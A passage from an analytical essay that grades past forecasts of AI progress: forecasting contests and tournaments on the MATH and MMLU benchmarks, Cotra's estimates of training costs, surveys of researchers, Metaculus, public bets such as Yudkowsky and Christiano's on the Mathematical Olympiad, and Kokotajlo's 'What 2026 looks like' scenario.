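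Hypermind's software also limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong general record, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the MMLU result outside his range. On MATH, he was 90% sure that even without the limit, the result would have beaten his 95th percentile, the score he would have given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their record and their interest in AI. They worked without any such limit, and the score that Minerva reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

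There was a precedent for such a jump on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Forecasters also had reason to allow for a wide range of outcomes, because few people had tried to improve on the first MATH results when the contest opened.

AI researchers might have done even worse than the contestants. In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that the contestants expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, because he expected slower progress. He thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. But Cotra and Piper found no other researcher who had written down a forecast, so his view of the field is based on conversations.

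On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but neither result surprised him. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, although he thought Metaculus had done slightly better. He ranked the AI experts in a large 2022 tournament third, the superforecasters in the same tournament, who are generalists with strong measured records on past questions, fourth, and Hypermind's forecasters last.

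Hypermind's contestants had four more weeks than Steinhardt and could read his published reasoning, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two published advances would already give about 74%.

The tournament groups' places in the ranking were less certain, because the organizers had asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, not 2023, and Steinhardt had no results to grade the forecasts against. Instead he used newer Metaculus forecasts to estimate how likely the 2024 scores were to exceed each group's 95th percentile. For MMLU, he estimated 50% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. He was therefore grading these groups with forecasts from Metaculus, which was also in the ranking. The whole ranking is also based on two benchmarks, and the MATH question on Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art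 performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), drew only 60 forecasters in three years.

Steinhardt published his reasons along with his numbers. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because companies would build larger general models, and GPT-4 then set the record without special training for the test. This is the clearest case in these contests of an argument from scale producing a good forecast. He did less well on the details of MATH, where he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data.

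Later benchmark forecasts have been much closer than those for MATH in 2022, when the best score was four times what forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%).

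### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that Steinhardt used in his ranking. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They discussed the questions in teams, and the organizers rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

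By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
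| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but they did not consider any of them likely. If the four questions were independent, multiplying their ratios would make the results about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be very strong evidence. But rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so the true figure must be much smaller.

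Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. One reason is that experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may have had the usual optimism of specialists in a field where optimism happened to be right.

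The institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither formula, although both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

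On these questions, four months of research and discussion produced forecasts that were not measurably more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation of past data. This supports the believers' habit of trusting trendlines over clever arguments that they will bend, but it also makes the habit weaker evidence of special insight.

The finding is much weaker evidence about AI itself. It covers all 38 questions, and the institute explains that many of them concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple formulas are hard to beat. A formula that assumed no change would have failed badly on MATH. Extending a trend would have helped only if the forecaster chose the right one. The trend that Hendrycks and colleagues drew from model size in 2021 implied that 40% was out of reach. By the summer of 2022, a chart of the best MATH scores over time would have shown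 a nearly flat line followed by one very large jump.

The tournament offers one indirect test of the believers. Many rationalists who expected scaling to work also feared the results, so people very worried about AI might have had unusual expectations for the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The institute later found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. These results give no sign that the worried participants foresaw the next two or three years much better than the others did, although worry about AI is not the same as belief in scaling, and not all 38 questions were about AI.

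### Training costs and Cotra's model

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the best evidence of what someone close to the believers expected companies to spend on their largest training runs. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the project had grown out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, although the conclusions were her own. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate when it might arrive, she had to forecast that spending.

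Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with $300 million as a more conservative figure. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, two years after her forecast, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of $35 million for the end of 2024, and the experts gave $60 million. Some of the gap comes from the extra year in Cotra's forecast, and some from her allowance for secret runs, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. The tournament question also included unreleased models, but the participants didn't mention them in their written reasons.

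Cotra started from what companies like Google could afford and from OpenAI's 2018 analysis of how fast training runs were growing, while most superforecasters took the current cost of a training run and added a modest amount. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes the superforecaster teams' explanations. One team pointed out that OpenAI's trend implied a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others noted that technology companies were cutting budgets, or expected a shortage of text to keep models small. One team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

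These arguments were sensible, and the trend in OpenAI's analysis had slowed. Cotra's forecasts for the first two years also look too high. She thought it quite likely that some run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. These amounts are far above the cost of GPT-3, though a secret run could have been larger than GPT-3. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely. In 2023, after GPT-4, she wrote that one would probably happen by 2025.

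GPT-4 had already passed the superforecasters' cost figure for the end of 2024 while they were still discussing it. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the largest training runs cost about $60 million, and Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The model was finished but still secret in August 2022, when OpenAI was already demonstrating it.

Cotra's $1 billion forecast is harder to check, because companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. Her forecast was closer in ratio terms than the superforecasters' if the largest run cost more than about $187 million, the geometric mean of the two. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reviewed her model against Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025 and found that she had been close on the growth of spending. This doesn't establish that any single run reached $1 billion by 2025, but she understood the direction better than the superforecasters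 did.

The experts might have done better without the tournament's discussions. A reader of the full results pointed out in a comment on Cotra and Piper's article that the experts began with much higher cost forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them after the two groups talked. The groups' final median forecasts for 2030 were between $100 million and $180 million. The samples were small, though. The questions that Hadshar compared with Cotra's model had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, and five or six of those experts specialized in AI.

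Cotra's serious mistake was to underestimate gains in training efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, and she assumed that this would make each unit of compute go about 30% further every year. Alexander puts the real improvement at 200% a year, or a tripling. Over five years, the first rate makes a unit of compute about 4 times as effective, and the second about 240 times.

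Cotra had started from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match the 2012 system AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because it is a broader goal than one benchmark and researchers can't optimize for it directly. Alexander attributes the error to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

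Alexander defends the model by saying that correcting this one number would have brought its forecast very close to current expectations. A later version by Tom Davidson, another researcher, put human-level AI in 2043, and with Epoch's figures the same calculation gives 2030. But the correction also matters for the scaling hypothesis. By Epoch's figures, the compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3. Together these give nearly elevenfold annual growth, and on a logarithmic scale almost half of it came from better methods. Cotra was right to model progress as smooth and measurable, but she greatly underestimated how much everything except scale would contribute.

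### What researchers expected

The longest record of researchers' expectations comes from Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts. In 2016 she asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Of the people she contacted, 352, or 21%, replied.

Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. Looking at the same answers, Cotra and Piper noticed that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming had advanced faster. For example, the researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in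 Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected it to beat the best people at Angry Birds in 2020, but it had not done so by the time Alexander wrote.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and a response rate of 17%. This time nine milestones had arrived by 2023, all earlier than the researchers expected, and eight of them fell outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

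The survey answers may reflect quick impressions more than considered beliefs, which would weaken their apparently strong support for the believers' claim that the field did not see language models coming. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median answer for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for every occupation was 2138. Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. In his view, the 2016 group did well partly because its usual guesses of five to ten years happened to end around the arrival of ChatGPT.

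Other surveys show researchers changing their minds slowly and unevenly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from 2019, the year of GPT-2, in which machine-learning researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2059. Grace's group asked again in 2023, after ChatGPT, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers moved 21 of the 32 milestones earlier and 11 later, with an average change of only one year.

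None of those questions mentioned scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022, asked about it directly. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, were asked whether scaling up existing methods could solve "practically any important problem" in the field. A large majority said no. When asked which area would bring the most influential advances over the next ten years, the largest group chose better ways of defining problems and tasks, ahead of scaling up hardware and data.

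This confirms that strong belief in scaling was a minority position among specialists only months before ChatGPT. The respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues held it, perhaps because believers were so visible. But the statement they rejected was an extreme form of the scaling hypothesis. Someone could have expected GPT-4 to be an enormous improvement and still doubted that scaling would solve nearly everything, so the survey can't be scored as a forecast of GPT-4.

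### Metaculus as a stand-in

Metaculus is the closest proxy for the believers in these comparisons. People who follow forecasting say that its users include unusually many rationalists and effective altruists worried about AI, as well as people who work in the field. This is only an impression, and anyone in the world can join. Metaculus also gives more weight to users who have been accurate before, so its good result on MATH and MMLU may be due as much to how it combines forecasts as to what its users believed. Private knowledge could also help such a group. One forecaster who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament withdrew from the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score.

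One Metaculus question asks when an AI will pass a set of tests that includes the SAT, a video game and a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google described a large language model called PaLM. According to Alexander, PaLM's design was no more advanced than GPT-3's, but it had far more computing power behind it and performed better, as the scaling laws implied. Several users gave this as their reason for changing their forecasts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised almost everyone else but hardly changed the forecast date.

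So these Metaculus users reacted to evidence about scaling months before the public reacted to a product. But people who firmly understood the scaling curves should not have added 15 years to their forecast between GPT-3 and PaLM, and one highly ranked user complained that the group's forecast had been badly out of step with progress before it dropped. Metaculus's wider record on AI is also mixed. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared Metaculus's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI.

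## Public bets between believers and doubters

The contests and surveys compared groups of forecasters, none made up of scaling believers. A public bet puts one named person on each side, and the two have to agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. Between late 2021 and early 2023, people on LessWrong and related blogs made several such bets about how fast AI would improve. The side that expected faster progress has won every bet settled so far, but the winners were not always scaling believers, and the losers were mostly not the well-known skeptics.

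### Alexander and Vitor on image generators

In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such mistakes, and expected them to go away after "a few months" of research. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that these programs had no internal model of the world. He also said that in 2020 Alexander had expected GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. Such models would have been nearly 600 times the size of GPT-3. The largest comparable models in 2022 had about half a trillion parameters.

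They bet $100 at even odds on whether an image program could draw three of five scenes, with every detail right, by 1 June 2025. Alexander bet that one could. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a raven holding a key while perched on the shoulder of a woman in a library. Another was a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. Robots could replace the people in the scenes because some programs refused to draw people at the time.

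In January 2024, the outside evaluators who had allowed Alexander only one scene in September 2022 checked again, because a forecasting contest had asked whether any program would win him the bet by the end of 2023. Prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, but DALL-E 3 got only two scenes right and still left the bell off the llama's tail. Alexander judged that a newer version of Imagen got three right in December 2024, though no outside judge confirmed it. After GPT-4o drew all five, Branwen ruled that Alexander had won. Branwen counted an orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but the other four scenes were already one more than Alexander needed.

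The claim Alexander bet on was right, but the estimate of "a few months" was wrong. The improvement took two and a half years by his own grading and three by Branwen's. Giving himself three years was sensible, but he won on a much weaker claim than the one that started the argument. If the deadline had been the end of 2023, Vitor would have won.

### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 labour economics course, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped and that AI was probably no exception. In January 2023 he bet $500 at even odds against Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI.

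By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam only once. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two months later, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan graded its answers in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 earned an A, and only three of his students had done better. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had written. Its lowest score was 3 out of 10, on a question about licensing car mechanics that needed only basic supply and demand.

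Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has a 50% chance of an A and the exams are independent, the chance of at least five As out of six is 7 in 64, or 11%, so he had thought he was very likely to win. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he wrote that base rates had clearly failed him and put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%, but he did not concede. That range corresponds to about a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

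Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the exam in its training data, since he had posted it on his blog. But *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 later scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, where 50 was enough for an A. It did much worse on another economist's test. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a teacher at the University of Rochester reports that it scored 4 out of 90 on nine questions from recent final exams. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave GPT-4 the original exam himself and tried to grade it as strictly as Caplan would. He also gave it an A, but not by a wide margin, and he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

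The bet appears to be still open. The results so far show that a general rule about overhyped technologies was a poor guide to this one. They are weaker evidence of Barnett's foresight, because GPT-4 already existed when he made the bet.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, but they disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected fairly steady progress that people could forecast by extending trends. Yudkowsky thought that trends often break, and that smooth curves are little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. In November 2021 they looked for something to bet on, and settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

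In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the final probabilities as at least 16% for Yudkowsky and at most 8% for himself. He had started at 4%, then looked through past IMO exams and found that in some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament ended up close to Christiano's figure, and the superforecasters well below it.

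No money was at stake. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so if it happened, someone who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky's opinion twice as much weight. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain much less, because his 92% for that outcome was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano called the larger gain "1 bit of epistemic credit", since one bit corresponds to a doubling of the odds. When a reader objected that a single question deserved less weight than that, Christiano largely agreed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for more than a few hours.

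In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI did not officially enter and instead tested its model on the problems itself. According to a comment under Christiano's post, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

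Yudkowsky won even though he thought the event would probably not happen. His Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that believers won by trusting trendlines, because Christiano put more faith in smooth trends and did worse. He had written beforehand that an early gold medal would be evidence against "a slow march of smooth ML scaling" and for the importance of engineering effort and social factors. But he had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about extrapolation in general, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

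The medal depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that five of the six were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, while the sixth was among the three hardest since 2000. A system could win gold in 2025 by reliably solving the easier ones, and Epoch AI thought existing systems had already been close to that level. OpenAI's model solved the first five and gave no answer to the sixth. The result therefore did not count against Christiano's separate forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years.

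Even Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's IMO result, had not expected it. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, his doctoral advisor, Steinhardt, asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

Barnett had taken the skeptical side nine months before he bet on AI against Caplan. In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a probability of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one would happen by a fixed date.

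Two readers accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 that at least two milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger made the same bet with a deadline of 1 January 2030, but he risked $1,500 to win $500, so he had to be more than 75% sure to expect a profit. Barnett said when they made that bet that he expected to lose, but he and Besiroglu needed only more than a 25% chance of winning to expect a profit.

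One reader objected that the offer did not contradict the post, because someone who thinks a danger is 30% likely has no reason to accept an even bet on it. Barnett replied that his milestones fell far short of general AI, so anyone who gave general AI a 30% chance should be much more confident that the milestones would be met.

Barnett changed his mind within months. After Google's Minerva model passed 50% on MATH in June 2022, he put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. He had relied on other people's statements that MATH was very hard, and downloaded and read the problems only after Minerva's result. He later estimated that about 80% were routine exercises. He also noticed that the previous record came from a version of GPT-2, and that the people who set it had not given any larger model the same extra training.

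In hindsight, Barnett thought nearly all the milestones had been badly chosen. An 80% score on MMLU is less impressive than it sounds because guessing earns marks, and the programming test accepted some wrong programs as correct. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still considered a good choice. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, although he did not think he had technically lost yet. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

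| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Average scores are above 90%; a score over 80% in all 57 subjects is harder to confirm |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Far short of 10³⁰; companies rarely publish what they spend |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models, but developers rarely report this score |
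| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed | No published test appears to show the required error rate of under 1% |
| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla has not published the figures that the terms require |

The MATH and Olympiad results were enough to decide the bet before the 2026 deadline, so the early concessions were correct. The two milestones that require machines to move safely in the physical world show the least sign of success. That fits both the believers' claim about language models and LeCun's view that text is a poor way to learn physical skills.

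Barnett lost one bet and is likely to win the other, but the fact that he changed sides is better evidence of good judgment than either outcome. He looked at the problems, saw that he had been wrong, said so in public and paid. The bet he lost also shows how much the result can depend on the choice of test, since a doubter who had picked seven tasks for robots would still be winning.

### Marcus, Musk and Brundage

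The largest proposed bet, for $500,000, never happened. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if general AI did not exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged him to bet on it. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things: understand a new novel, understand a new film, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

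*Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a post on Alexander's blog, reported that forecasters on Metaculus thought Musk's side would probably win. Musk never accepted the bet. His silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because it may reflect either doubt or a lack of interest.

After GPT-4, Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two published on 30 December 2024, sets out their bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel both men accept. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead.

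Four of the five tasks from 2022 are on the new list, which leaves out only the cooking. If AI did all four, Brundage would still need four of the other six, which include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. In early 2025, users of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but they also gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of his five original tasks before 2030. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025.

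Neither list requires the AI to work in a particular way. A system that added explicit rules to a language model, as Marcus recommends, would count for Brundage just as much as a larger GPT. The bet is therefore about how fast AI improves, and a win for either man would not settle their disagreement about scaling.

### Small stakes and willing opponents

Caplan's record shows how misleading a run of wins can be. He wrote on Econlib that one win, like one tennis match, may be luck, but that someone who wins 10 bets out of 10 almost certainly has better knowledge and judgment. He had won 20 out of 20 at the time. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he had since passed 20 bets and still not lost any. The chance of winning 20 coin tosses in a row is about one in a million.

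A winning streak in bets is weaker evidence of skill than the same streak in calling coin tosses, because people choose which bets to make. If each dramatic change has a 5% chance of happening, someone who always bets against dramatic change has a 36% chance of winning 20 bets in a row without knowing anything about the subjects. A reader of Caplan's post made the same point about technology, arguing that always predicting "no" is right more than 95% of the time but misses every technology that transforms the world. Caplan had a long winning record and was still wrong when such a technology arrived.

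Believers can cite far fewer bets, and the results are not independent. Better language models helped decide most of the bets, so several wins may come from being right about a single development.

The stakes were also small, from nothing to $1,500 a person in the completed bets, which is not enough to make most professionals spend weeks on research. Barnett worried more about his reputation than the money. He also said he had never been very confident of winning, only confident enough for the bet to seem worthwhile. An even bet shows whether someone thinks the chance is above or below 50%, but not whether they think it is 51% or 99%.

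Someone who expects AI to transform or destroy the world has a further reason not to bet, because the winnings might arrive when money no longer matters. Some readers gave this as their reason for refusing Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. One way around this is for the doubter to pay first, as Caplan did in an earlier bet with Yudkowsky on whether the world would end by 2030. Yudkowsky will have to pay him back if the world survives. It is hard to tell whether people turned down the 2022 offer because of its terms or because they were less sure than they sounded. One commenter thought that dozens or even hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines had seen it, and only two ended up with a bet.

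Most of the bettors also came from the same circle. Alexander, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Barnett all wrote for rationalist readers, and Branwen, who judged the image bet, was the believers' best-known essayist. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that another LessWrong writer made against Michael Vassar after GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also well known on LessWrong, was to settle disputes. Barnett and Caplan have a second bet, which Barnett wins if world economic output grows by more than 30% in a single year before 2043 (*Explosive Growth Bet*).

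LeCun, Bender and Chollet took part in none of these bets, and Marcus stayed out of the image bet. Vitor was a blog commenter, and Caplan is an economist who applied a general rule about new technology. The bets are good evidence that some people in and around the rationalist community expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they hardly test that community against the academic skeptics.

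In the table, the person who expected faster progress comes first in each pair.

| Bet | Date | Stakes | What the first side needs | Judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | November 2021, restated in 2022 | Reputation; 16% against 8% | Olympiad gold by 2025 | None named | Yudkowsky won in July 2025 |
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu | April 2022 | $500 each | Two of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | Published criteria | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
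| Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu | April 2022 | $1,500 against $500 | Two of seven milestones by 1 January 2030 | Published criteria | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Musk and Marcus | June 2022 | $500,000 offered | Three of five tasks by the end of 2029 | None agreed | Musk did not accept |
| Alexander and Vitor | June 2022 | $100 each | Three of five scenes by June 2025 | Branwen | Alexander won in June 2025 |
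| Barnett and Caplan | January 2023 | $500 each | An A on five of six exams by 30 January 2029 | Caplan, with appeal to Tabarrok | Open; Barnett is the clear favourite |
| Brundage and Marcus | December 2024 | $20,000 against $2,000, to charity | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | A panel both accept | Open |

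## Written forecasts of 2020 to 2022 and their later grades

A bet tests one claim that two people have agreed on. Some believers also wrote down what they expected over several years, without an opponent, and they or others later graded these forecasts. The best-known example is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring.

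### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* in August 2021, a year after GPT-3 and more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and he said he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

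| Year | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "The hype is building." Giant models that handle images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | ChatGPT set off the hype in the last weeks of the year, but its model handled only text |
| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which revenue covers within a year or so | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue soon far exceeded that; the model's size is secret |
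| 2024 | "We don't see anything substantially bigger." The US and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads | Companies trained some bigger models; the US had already restricted chip exports in 2022; propaganda stayed limited |
| 2025 | "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." Developers make them work for longer before answering | Reasoning models and agents did this |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and political camps use separate versions of the internet | Assistants arrived, and more than a billion people use AI; the internet did not split |

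The figure of half a trillion parameters was close. *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 540 billion for Google's PaLM and 530 billion for Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest single networks publicly known. However, both worked only with text and had been released by the spring of 2022.

The entry for 2025 is the most impressive. Kokotajlo expected developers to get better answers by running models for longer in what he called bureaucracies, now known as agent frameworks, in which several AI programs call on one another and check one another's work. In his scenario, models also write notes to themselves as they work, which resembles how OpenAI's o3 reasons. But in the entry for 2024, this works poorly because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish even after extra training. OpenAI released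 o1, its first model trained to reason this way, in September 2024, so Kokotajlo had the right idea but was a little too pessimistic about the timing.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo how he had made his forecast. He said he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be trained to write it, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can be trained to write at length before answering, and then several chatbots can work together. For the size and cost of models, he extended the trends in Cotra's work. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

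OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he posted the scenario, so he did not write it as an employee with access to secret results. He has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right. If he remembers correctly, the scenario described what some insiders already expected and was not his guess alone.

### Spicer's grades

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer scored each prediction in the 2022 to 2024 entries for correctness and difficulty on Arb's scale. His yearly counts follow.

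| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

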